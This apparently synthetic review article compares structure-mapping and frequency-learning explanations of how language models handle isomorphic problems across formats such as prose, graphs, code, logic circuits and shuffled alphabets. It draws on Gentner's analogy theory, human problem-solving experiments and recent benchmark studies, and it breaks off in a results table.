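# Structure mapping versus surface-frequency learning: how language models solve the same problem in different formats

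## The two explanations and what each predicts

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. People give them problems in many formats, including ordinary prose, graphs, computer code and different alphabets. A model may solve a scheduling problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. Researchers have two main explanations for the cases where it succeeds.

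The first explanation is structure mapping, an idea from the psychology of analogy. On this view, the model has learned a procedure that works in any format, and it applies the procedure to a new problem by matching the relations in that problem to those in familiar problems. The second is frequency learning, in which success depends on how often relevant material appeared in the training data. A rare format or odd phrasing can then make the model fail a problem that is otherwise no harder than similar ones. Success on prose is some evidence about how a model will do on code if the model maps structure, but it may be very little evidence if the model relies on frequency.

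### A salad in three formats

The planning study *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example that, in prose, goes roughly like this. Preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, preparing the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5. Both preparations must come before the serving. With unlimited helpers, how soon can the salad be ready?

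The graph format drops the kitchen. It gives an adjacency list, which names for each step the steps that directly follow it, and a second list with the durations:

```
{'START': ['1', '2'], '1': ['3'], '2': ['3'], '3': ['END'], 'END': []}
{'1': '30 min', '2': '10 min', '3': '5 min'}
```

START and END take no time, and the question is now how long the longest path between them takes. The code format supplies a Python function that searches for longest paths and asks for its output on an input such as this one:

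```
{811: [(639, 30), (339, 10)], 639: [(621, 5)],
 339: [(621, 5)], 621: [(833, 0)], 833: []}
```

Node 811 is the start, 639 is the salad, 339 the dressing, 621 the serving and 833 the end. The node numbers are arbitrary, and each step's duration is on the link that leads into it.

One procedure solves all three problems. It goes through the steps in an order that respects the constraints and adds each step's duration to the latest finishing time among the steps it has to wait for. The salad is ready at minute 30 and the dressing at minute 10, so serving starts at minute 30 and ends at minute 35. Problems like these, whose parts and relations correspond one to one, are isomorphic.

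A wrong answer can suggest which shortcut a model took. A model that adds up all the durations gets 45 from the prose or the graph, and Lin and colleagues observed this kind of error in a small model. (Adding up the durations in the code gives 50, because the five minutes of serving appear on two links.) An answer of 30 suggests that the model took the longest single step, and 15 suggests that it followed the dressing and ignored the salad. The correct answer, 35, is weaker evidence of how the model solved the problem, because a model that follows only the first chain it encounters also gets 35. Swapping the two preparation times would reveal that shortcut, because the correct answer would still be 35 but the first chain would give 15. A good test therefore needs problems on which the shortcuts and the procedure give different answers.

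### Structure mapping

The first explanation draws on a theory of how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), starts from the observation that counting shared features does not explain why an analogy is good. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. If both tended to be cylindrical, the analogy would be no better, and their difference in size does not make it worse. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 2 is much more similar to 3 than 200 is.

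Gentner's solution was to sort knowledge by its form. Objects are things such as the sun. Attributes apply to one object, as in YELLOW(sun), while relations connect two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction CAUSES the planet to revolve. An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar domain, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. The person interpreting it pairs up the objects, discards their attributes and tries to keep the relations. When we hear that the atom is like the solar system, we match the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. We then infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

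Some relations also fail to carry over. Under the principle of systematicity, people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass is connected to attraction, distance and revolution. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to revolve around the planet. Making the planet hotter would have no comparable effect. Gentner made this preference depend only on how the relations nest and connect, not on what they are about. Otherwise an analogy could not teach people anything they did not already find plausible.

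Two further constraints complete the modern version. One-to-one mapping gives each object at most one partner. It appears in the 1983 article only in a footnote, as something most explanatory analogies satisfy. Parallel connectivity requires that if two relations match, the things they relate must match as well, in the same roles. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write it as

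Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂.

*Analogy*, an encyclopedia article by Gentner (2025), lists both constraints first among the hallmarks of analogical mapping. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) cites a rival account by Holyoak and Thagard, which treats one-to-one mapping as a preference to be weighed against similarity of meaning and the purpose of the analogy, rather than as a strict requirement.

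In the salad example, the prose version is the base and the code version is the target. Step 1 corresponds to node 639, step 2 to node 339, and step 3 to node 621, while "must precede" corresponds to a link between nodes. One-to-one mapping prevents node 639 from standing for both preparation steps. Parallel connectivity means that if "step 1 precedes step 3" is matched to the link from 639 to 621, then step 1 must be matched to 639 and step 3 to 621. The mapping leaves out the fact that the steps involve food.

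Durations are harder to classify. "Takes 30 minutes" is an attribute of one step, so a strict application of the rules would discard it. But "takes longer than" holds between two steps, and Gentner counts a comparison between two objects of the same domain as a relation. Together with the ordering constraints, this comparison determines which branch sets the finishing time. The last part of the theory is inference, in which the mapping carries over to the target, as a candidate, anything in the base's connected system that the target still lacks. Someone who knows that the serving must wait for the slower preparation can infer that node 621 must take the larger of two sums. The inference still needs checking, because a good alignment does not guarantee a true conclusion.

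In 1989, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner implemented the theory in a program called the structure-mapping engine. As Donvito and Lieto describe it, the engine takes symbolic descriptions of the two domains and first forms match hypotheses, which are candidate pairings between the descriptions. For a pair of relations, it checks whether their arguments can be paired too. It filters out pairings that would match one object with two others, then assembles the remaining hypotheses into global mappings and selects the best. In the salad example, 639 and 339 occupy the same position in the graph, so the ordering constraints alone would allow either to stand for step 1, and the relation "takes longer than" decides between them.

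The engine has a large advantage over a language model because someone has already described both domains in a common vocabulary. Gentner's theory assumes that matching relations are identical, or that we can break them down until they are. In the salad problem, "must precede" and a pair of numbers in brackets therefore have to become the same relation before any mapping can start. A language model gets only the text. Donvito and Lieto place language models among systems that reproduce human outputs by quite different internal mechanisms. Saying that a model does structure mapping therefore means only that relations, rather than the look of the objects, determine what it does, not that it runs anything like the engine.

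### What "frequency" counts

A model can solve the salad problem by frequency learning, without any alignment. Suppose it has seen thousands of short cooking schedules in prose, and in most of them the answer was the largest number plus the last one. Applying that rule here gives 35. The rule would not help with a long schedule that has several branches, and there is no reason to expect it to work when node numbers replace recipe steps.

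In this debate, "frequency" can refer to several quantities that don't always vary together. One is how often particular words or answers occur. If "35 minutes" is a common string and "37 minutes" a rare one, a model might do better on the original salad problem than on a version whose serving takes seven minutes, although the procedure is the same. Another is how often a kind of task occurs in a given format. Longest-path problems, for example, might be more common as Python exercises than as stories about cooking, or less common. A third is how many structurally related problems the model has learned, in any format. Lin and colleagues use this third meaning. Their frequency-based hypothesis attributes success to a large number of related training problems. They contrast this with the closeness of the best matches, which they measure by analogical strength, a score that gives relations more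 weight than single items.

An explanation based on the number of related problems a model has learned partly overlaps with structure mapping. If a model does better on a code problem because it has learned many prose problems with a similar graph, then something in the model already responds to the graph. A result in favour of that kind of frequency would therefore not support the view that models respond only to wording. It would indicate that the structural knowledge comes from many examples, rather than from a few close ones as the analogy hypothesis holds. Evidence about words, answers or formats bears much more directly on whether there is a common procedure at all.

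Surface similarity is another variable, and it describes how alike two texts are in words, symbols, numbers or layout, whereas frequency is a count over a whole training set. A single near-copy of the salad problem in the training data would have very high surface similarity but a frequency of one. Ten thousand factory schedules would give a high count of related problems that share hardly any words with the salad problem.

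Petersen and colleagues lay out Gentner's kinds of comparison along two axes, likeness of attributes and likeness of relations, and the salad fits them well:

- A fruit salad with two parallel preparations and a serving step is literally similar to the original, in attributes and in relations.
- The code version is an analogy: the relations match and little else does.
- A salad with the original wording and durations, except that the dressing must now wait until the salad is prepared, is what Gentner calls a mere appearance match. It looks almost the same, but the steps now form a single chain and the correct answer is 45.

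The altered salad problem is useful because a model that goes by appearance will answer 35, and a model that always adds will be right for the wrong reason. Such problems have to be constructed deliberately because, as Gentner's encyclopedia article notes, things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike too. The same presumably holds for ordinary text, so a test set of naturally occurring problems will tend to confound both kinds of similarity with frequency.

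A middle position may well be the most plausible. A model could have one procedure for finding longest paths but separate ways of reading prose, adjacency lists and code into it. How well it reads a format could depend heavily on how often that format appeared in its training data, while the later steps are the same for all formats. Accuracy would then follow format frequency even though the model has a shared procedure. Average scores by format cannot distinguish this model from one with three unrelated sets of heuristics.

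### How people do

People are the standard example of creatures that can map structure, but they are surprisingly bad at doing it unprompted. In the classic experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force on any one road would set off mines, so he divides his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. The students were then given a medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength they also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and at a lower strength they harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

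In one experiment, students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the converging-rays solution. Of the 15 without a hint, 3 found it, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of these three had noticed the analogy. The two groups recalled the story about equally well, so memory does not explain the difference. A further experiment dropped the irrelevant stories. Without a hint, 41% of students solved the puzzle when they read the story before it, and 35% did so right after reading the story in the middle of their attempts. After everyone had the hint, the total across both groups reached 76%. Of 10 students who read an unrelated story instead, one found the solution. The groups were small and there was only one target problem, but the gap between the hint and no-hint groups in the first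 of these experiments is too wide to attribute to chance.

Psychologists therefore distinguish retrieval, which is calling the right earlier case to mind, from mapping, which is aligning that case with the new one. The students could map but failed to retrieve, and retrieval relies on surface similarity. In a 2015 study reported in Gentner's encyclopedia article, Trench and Minervino used popular films people had already seen, to answer the complaint that memorised laboratory stories are unnatural. Participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation analogous to one in a film. Seventy per cent drew on the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, and 30 per cent when it did not. Experts are better at retrieving by structure alone.

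Petersen and colleagues suggest that a language model's training data serves as its memory. If so, a model that solves a problem in prose but fails on the code version may lack the procedure for code, or it may have the procedure and not use it. Researchers can apply Gick and Holyoak's manipulation directly by telling the model that the problem is really a scheduling problem and checking whether accuracy recovers.

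Mapping can also produce wrong answers, so a wrong answer does not prove that someone relied on surface features. In another of their stories, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. The puzzle states that an operation is impossible, but 80% of the students who read this story proposed operating on the patient or pushing a tube through to the tumour, compared with 43% of the other students.

Puzzles with identical structure give a second line of evidence. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Starting in 1974, Hayes and Simon published studies of puzzles with the same possible states and moves, but about monsters holding globes. In one version the monsters pass the globes around; in another they change the globes' sizes. According to Kotovsky and Kushmerick's 1991 summary of the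 results, *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, people took about twice as long to solve the size-changing version. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon studied a wider set of these puzzles, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with discs and pegs.

They favour working-memory load as the explanation. To check a move in the passing version, a person compares globes that are visible. In the changing version, the person must first imagine the new size and then compare it with something else. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports a related experiment that fits this explanation. People who could manipulate the puzzle directly solved the size-changing version in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper.

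Kotovsky and Kushmerick describe a long exploratory phase, slower in the harder versions of the puzzle, after which people are no nearer the goal than when they began. Once they have learned the rules, they solve the puzzle quickly and with almost no mistakes, and this final phase is virtually the same in every version. It looks very much as if people solve every version in the same way, and the format affects how hard it is to learn the rules. Transfer from one puzzle to another is less consistent. Gick and Holyoak note that Hayes and Simon found it between versions of the Tower of Hanoi, while Reed, Ernst and Banerji found none between two river-crossing puzzles unless they told people which parts corresponded.

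A large effect of format does not by itself refute structure mapping, because people who map structure also show such effects. The human results show only that format effects and structure mapping are compatible, and a model may do worse in some formats for reasons other than a memory load like ours. Equal accuracy across formats does not prove structure mapping either, since a model may have had plenty of practice in each.

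### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations predict different results most clearly in four kinds of test. Researchers can present a format that the model has rarely or never seen for that task. They can set a counterfactual task, which changes one convention of a familiar task, such as the order of the alphabet, so that the procedure stays the same but the wording becomes rare. They can train the model in a single format and check for cross-format transfer, an improvement in the other formats. They can also examine the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it as it processes text. The most precise method for this is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another to see what effect it has.

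The predictions in the frequency column below assume that performance depends on how familiar the wording and format are. If it depended instead on the number of structurally related problems learned in any format, the frequency explanation would also predict some transfer between formats, and more transfer as that number grew.

| Test | Structure mapping | Frequency learning | Shared procedure, separate reading of each format |
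|---|---|---|---|
| New format | Accuracy largely holds once the notation is clear; the same problems stay hard | Accuracy falls with the rarity of the format; shortcuts such as adding everything return | Accuracy falls, but recovers when someone explains the notation or translates the problem |
| Rare variant of a familiar task | Small loss if the prompt states the changed convention | Large loss; many errors are answers that would be right under the usual convention | Loss where the variant makes the input harder to read, little loss in the steps after that |
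| Training in one format | Clear gains on isomorphic problems in other formats | Gains stay mostly in the trained format | Gains spread to formats the model already reads well; a little practice opens up the others |
| Internal activity | The same relations and intermediate results appear in every format, and patching them across formats changes the answer as the procedure requires | Mostly separate activity for each format; patching across formats has no orderly effect | Separate activity early on and common activity later; patching works only after the model has read the problem in |

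## One model, the same problem in several formats

The simplest way to look for a procedure that works in any format is to rewrite a problem and see whether the same model still solves it. A model is invariant to format if its success never depends on the format. A model that works only on the relations in a problem should come close to this once it has read the problem in. Three studies from 2026 tested this with algebra, logic circuits and standard benchmarks. Their results also show how hard it is to change a problem's format without changing anything else.

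### Stories and equations

In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 85 school algebra problems as a story, as a symbolic equation and as a "word-equation", which describes the equation in prose. In one story, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, the whole trip takes six hours, and the solver must find how far he went. The equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. In the word-equation, the task is to find a number that gives 6 when multiplied by the sum of 1 divided by 20 and 1 divided by 3.

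Nath and colleagues told five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, to reply with only the final answer. Average accuracy across the models differed between formats. Nath and colleagues describe the differences as modest, but they plot the accuracies without giving the numbers. Their significance tests don't establish whether the differences are real, because each test compares direct answers with answers the models computed by writing code, within a single format. They also report that models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong, which a small difference in average accuracy can hide.

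Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret. The symbolic version skips the step that many pupils find hardest, which is turning the story into an equation. It also removes an ambiguity in the story, where "how far" could mean the distance one way (about 15.7 miles) or the round trip (31.3). A fourth version kept the story but changed the numbers to 10 and 2 miles per hour and five hours, to test whether models depend on particular numbers. This change also turns 23x/60 = 6 into 3x/5 = 5, which is easier to solve without written working.

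### Fifteen ways to write a circuit

The gaps are far larger in a study of logic circuits. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, generated random circuits with five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates. A gate combines signals that are 0 or 1; an AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Yang and colleagues wrote each circuit in 15 formats and asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-chat how many of its outputs would change if one input flipped. Prompt length is in tokens, the chunks into which a model's input is divided.

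| Format | Prompt length (Qwen3-32B) | Qwen3-32B, % right | GPT-5-chat, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expression | 253 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Layered execution plan | 469 | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| Lisp tree | 327 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Netlist (hardware description) | 535 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| Graph adjacency | 541 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural language | 949 | 88.8 | 100.0 |
| Compact gate notation | 372 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
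| Dependency chain | 416 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Reverse Polish notation | 274 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Dataflow | 469 | 45.0 | 85.4 |
| Matrix | 1,988 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Constraint list | 648 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Partial truth table | 464 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Petri net | 1,002 | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| Signal trace | 423 | 12.5 | 20.4 |

Yang and colleagues report 100 circuits, but GPT-5-chat scored 21.25% on every run in two formats. That score is impossible with 100 circuits but would fit 17 out of 80.

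The paper also describes the 15 versions as strictly equivalent, but its examples contradict this. The signal trace lists the values that enter each gate but not where they come from, so a reader can't always work out what happens when an input flips. The compact notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR gates alike. Reverse Polish notation puts each operator after its inputs, which is unambiguous only if the reader knows how many inputs the operator takes, and here an OR gate may take two or three. The dependency chain writes a NOT gate as NOT(¬x), which literally means negating x twice. Some of the low and middling scores may therefore be due to defects in the notation.

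The scores at the bottom of the table are also oddly similar. GPT-5-chat scored between 20.4% and 21.3% in four very different formats, and Qwen3-32B matched it in two of them. The models may have fallen back on a default answer that happened to be right for about 17 of the 80 circuits, in which case the scores would not measure how difficult the formats are.

A fairer comparison is between the netlist and dataflow formats, because both name every gate, its type and its inputs, and the prompts are of similar length. Qwen3-32B solved 92.5% of the 80 circuits as netlists and 45% as dataflow. That gap of 38 circuits is much too large for chance, so this model's success depends on how the circuit is written. This kind of study cannot identify the cause. Dataflow notation may be rarer in the training data, its symbols may be harder to parse, or the model may have a procedure for netlists that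 it fails to apply to dataflow. GPT-5-chat drops much less, from 100% to 85.4%, so the gap also depends on the model.

### Rewriting that helps and rewriting that hurts

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could solve problems it had got wrong once they were reworded. They took 1,064 problems from eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and code, and had a language model rewrite them in three ways without seeing the answers. Decomposition spells out the subgoals. Typed Reformulation changes the type of task, such as by turning a command into a question about the result. Concept Reduction removes the story at three levels, the last of which is nearly symbolic. Two annotators judged whether a sample of 240 rewrites kept the task the same, and they agreed on 95% of them.

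Eight models averaged 56.0% on the original wording and 60.5% on the decomposed version. The other two kinds of rewrite scored 68.6% (Concept Reduction) and 63.4% (Typed Reformulation), but these figures are not comparable with the first two because a model could get credit for solving any one of several rewrites. If a model gets credit for answering any version correctly, including the original, the average is 83.6%.

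More attempts give more chances of a right answer, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o-mini. The model solved 43.7% of the problems on the first try, 54.8% with six tries at the original wording, and 60.3% with the original and five free paraphrases. It solved 76.0% with the original and the stored rewrites of all three kinds, so extra attempts and fresh wording explain only part of the gain.

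The benefit depended heavily on the type of problem. Typed Reformulation lowered accuracy by about 24 points on search and classification problems, even with the best of several rewrites. Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-4o decide whether and how to rewrite another 1,064 problems. Without any record of what had worked before, its rewrites lowered the models' accuracy by 5.6 points on the problems it chose to change. When it had the preferences learned from the first set, its rewrites raised accuracy by 11.0 points.

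These results don't show that the models lacked a procedure for the original problems. Listing the subgoals does part of the planning for the solver, so a gain from Decomposition may mean only that the model had trouble planning. In one of the successes, the rewrite may have helped mainly by making the request clearer. The original task was to add a tuple to a list, and GPT-4o-mini changed the existing list, while the test required a new one. When the problem was reworded to focus on what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed.

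### What else changes with the format

Formats can differ in how much of the solution they already contain. In Yang and colleagues' example circuit, the correct answer is that no output changes. One gate computes "input 3 or not input 3", which is always 1 and fixes both outputs. The Boolean expression puts the two terms side by side, (IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3), and leaves out every gate that doesn't affect an output. A model reading the netlist has to connect gates that appear in separate places to find the same fact. It could therefore use the same procedure on both formats and still do better on the Boolean expression, because there is less left to work out.

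Length does not explain the order of the scores in the circuit table, because natural language takes more than three times as many tokens as reverse Polish notation and both models still do better on natural language. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, kept prompts for the same problem to a similar length and still found gaps in accuracy. They presented three classic optimisation problems in textbook form and as everyday situations. In graph colouring, the solver must give connected nodes different colours while using as few colours as possible. The everyday version might involve a teacher who must divide students into as few groups as possible while keeping friends apart. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it solved 60.7% of 150 textbook colouring problems and on average about 54% of the everyday ones.

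In another condition, the model only had to translate the problem into code for an exact solver. GPT-4o's accuracy on colouring fell from 56.0% to about 12% between the textbook and everyday versions, and on finding the shortest round trip it fell from 86.0% to about 49%. These losses must come from reading the problem or writing the code, because the solver is exact. But Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on colouring rose from 14.0% to about 35%, so textbook wording is not always easier to translate.

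Duchnowski and colleagues also told the models which textbook problem the everyday one resembled. This hint was similar to the one Gick and Holyoak gave their students, but it helped less. The gap between the textbook and everyday versions persisted in most conditions, which suggests that failing to recall the right kind of problem explains at most part of it. Duchnowski and colleagues take their results as evidence that models depend heavily on what they saw in training. Textbook wording is probably more common in training data, but it also states the problem's structure more directly, and the study did not measure how often each wording appears.

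A problem can become much harder to read even when the task stays the same. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of either-or statements can all be true together. Accuracy was similar across six fixed sentence patterns, on topics such as teams, letters and locked doors. It was about 25 points lower when a language model had turned each statement into a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. An automatic check recovered the intended statement from 95.4% of these paragraphs on the first attempt, so the information was nearly always there. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to difficulty extracting the statements from the stories. This fits a model that has one procedure but reads some formats badly, much as people struggle with some versions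 of an isomorphic puzzle. However, the stories were also longer, which may have contributed to the loss.

Tokenization is harder to rule out. A model receives 3/4 and 0.75 as different sequences of tokens, and some sequences may be easier to calculate with. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems on 3,600 word problems whose quantities appeared as decimals, fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or converted units. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of one group of 1,000 problems in the original units and 69.9% after an exact conversion, such as from metres to centimetres. Among all its errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. That looks like trouble with conversion, but Atta-Duncan notes that the experiment did not vary the tokenizer, so it cannot show whether tokenization contributes to the differences.

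Scoring can also create a gap between formats. In the same study, every system at first appeared to do badly with scientific notation. The models often gave answers in the form 8.23 × 10³, which the scoring program could not read. Fixing the program removed most of the apparent drop, though gaps of about 10 points remained for two versions of one model. Rewriting the input can change how a model writes its answer, so researchers have to check that the scoring program handles all formats alike.

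### When the scores are equal

GPT-5-chat solved every circuit, whether it was written as a Boolean expression, a netlist, a graph or prose. But it may have learned each format from separate examples, since hardware code and logic textbooks are both common. Its perfect score also leaves no errors to compare across formats.

Averages can also hide changes on single problems. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested Gemma3-27B on logic questions before and after edits that kept their meaning. The model's accuracy hardly moved, but individual questions kept switching between right and wrong. Some results come close to invariance. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of school mathematics problems that differed in details such as names and numbers. When the model reasoned in prose, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and 1.8% of problems went from right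 to wrong. But these pairs shared a format, so they provide little evidence about whether prose and code draw on the same procedure.

Yang and colleagues averaged the activity of Qwen3-32B's last layer over the whole prompt for each circuit in each format. The averages fell into 15 tight clusters, one per format, with a silhouette score of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect separation. Format accounted for 96.8% of the variance. They conclude that the model never merges the formats. However, the score was already 0.94 at layer 0, before the model had done anything beyond looking up the tokens. An average over the whole prompt will largely reflect which tokens the prompt contains, and the formats could still share some activity despite the clustering.

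### Agreement problem by problem

A more informative comparison asks whether the model solves the same problems in both formats. Suppose that it gets 80 of 100 problems right in prose and 80 right in code. If success in one format had nothing to do with success in the other, we would expect it to get 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% right in both. Suppose instead that we observe 76:

| | Right in code | Wrong in code |
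|---|---|---|
| Right in prose | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong in prose | 4 | 16 |

The correlation is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible at this accuracy:

(0.76 − 0.64) / (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

A correlation of 0.75 does not establish that one procedure handles both formats, because two unrelated procedures could produce the same table if some problems are harder than others. Suppose the model always solves 75 of the problems in either format, and solves each of the other 25 with a probability of 20%, independently in prose and in code. On average, it then gets 75 + 25 × 0.2 = 80 right in each format and 75 + 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 right in both. These counts again give a correlation of 0.75, entirely because the problems differ in difficulty.

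Researchers can remove this effect by comparing problems of equal difficulty. Among the 25 hard problems, the model solves five in prose, five in code and one in both. That is the overlap expected if the two results were independent, so the correlation disappears. Researchers should measure difficulty separately from the answers being compared, for example by the number of steps and branches or the success rate over repeated runs. Another control pairs the prose version of each problem with the code version of a different problem that has the same size and similar numbers. If results agree as much across these pairs as across two versions of one problem, difficulty explains the agreement. If they agree more across two versions of one problem, something specific to the problem's structure matters. Researchers can also compare wrong answers. Lin and colleagues' small model sometimes added up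 all the durations in a schedule. If a model makes that mistake on the same problems in prose and in graphs, it is at least using the same shortcut in both.

Repeated runs are also useful because a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini solved 63.4% of the problems in the original wording, 64.4% in the decomposed version, and 73.1% in at least one of the two. So it solved 8.7% only in the original and 9.7% only after the rewrite, and the correlation between correctness on the two versions was about 0.60. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so random variation could account for some of these changes, which were nearly equal in both directions. It could hardly account for Atta-Duncan's result with Mistral, which solved 288 problems only in the original units and 7 only after conversion.

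The correlation also means less when the two accuracies are far apart. Qwen3-32B scored 92.5% on netlists and 45% on dataflow, so its correlation could not exceed 0.26 even if the model had solved the netlist version of every circuit it got right as dataflow. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the questions that a model gets right in every format. GLM4-9B, a small open model, got only 12.08% of questions right in all of their multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in and open-ended versions. This count has a similar weakness, since one difficult format can lower it, and guessing helps far more with true-or-false questions than with open-ended ones.

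Even if agreement between formats survives all these controls, the model may be using a separate procedure for each format. It might have learned to find longest paths once from cooking schedules and again from Python exercises, and both procedures might break down when two branches rejoin late. The model would then fail on the same problems in both formats, for the same structural reason, even though the two procedures share nothing.

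## Familiar puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

A model may have separate procedures for prose and for code because its training data contains plenty of both, but it is much less likely to have one for an alphabet that a researcher invented for a test. Since 2023, researchers have debated how models handle such alphabets, mostly using one small puzzle, the letter-string analogy. Nearly all the early results come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have replaced. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the arguments over how to interpret them still apply.

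### One puzzle, two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a way to study analogy with almost no background knowledge. A typical one is:

```
a b c d  →  a b c e
i j k l  →  ?
```

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. The answer i j k e, which replaces the last letter with e, is also defensible, but few people prefer it and researchers usually mark it wrong.

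Now suppose the alphabet starts with x y l k w b f z t n j r q and continues with a h v g m u o p d i c s e. Putting the letter from the same position in place of each letter above gives an isomorphic problem:

```
x y l k  →  x y l w
t n j r  →  ?
```

The answer to this counterfactual task is t n j q, because q comes after r in the puzzle's alphabet. Someone who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s, and someone who copies the new letter from the example will answer t n j w.

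To solve either version, one has to notice that the last letter changed, recognise how the new letter relates to the old one, match the last letter of the example with the last letter of the new string, and find the letter that is related to it in the same way. A model can recognise the relation and find the new letter from memory in the ordinary alphabet, but in the shuffled alphabet it has to use the list in the prompt for both. Much of the dispute is about whether a failure at those two steps should count as a failure of analogy.

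### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The letter-string problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing an out-of-place letter, and sorting. Harder problems also changed the form of the new string, for example by doubling its letters or reversing it. In a few, the new string was a series of words, such as "cold cool warm", and the answer ended in a word like "hot".

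GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students, and its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.7 across types. GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, a new task in which the solver works out the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of numbers. The best student answered every matrix problem correctly. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without any training on the tasks.

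The match with human difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks. Hodel and West (2023) pointed out in *Response* that hard problems may also have few worked solutions online, because people find them hard. If so, a model that depended on frequency would make many of the same mistakes as people.

The letter-string result has also proved the least stable. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. They confirmed the results on digit matrices and on analogies between stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

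### The counterexamples

Hodel and West objected that letter-string puzzles appear on a number of web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them there. They made up the shuffled alphabet above and increased the step from one place to two, so that x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question. The accuracy of 121 students at the University of Washington stayed high throughout.

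The students never saw the shuffled alphabet with steps of one, so this comparison with people changes both the alphabet and the step size. Hodel and West gave GPT-3 that version to check whether it could handle the new alphabet at all. It kept at least 30% of its ordinary accuracy on every kind of problem except moving the first letter back, and they counted this as a pass. This standard is lenient because a model could lose up to 70% of its accuracy and still meet it.

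In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number of moved letters. They also made alphabets out of symbols. Every prompt printed the alphabet, even the ordinary one, so the extra line of text cannot explain the results. People did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when letters had been moved, and worse still with symbols.

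Their extended study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), added harder letter strings, digit matrices and stories. The figures are percentages correct, all for models that are now superseded:

| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simple | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, one complication | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
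| Letter strings, two complications | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Letter strings, three complications | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5 | – | 81.3 | 81.0 |
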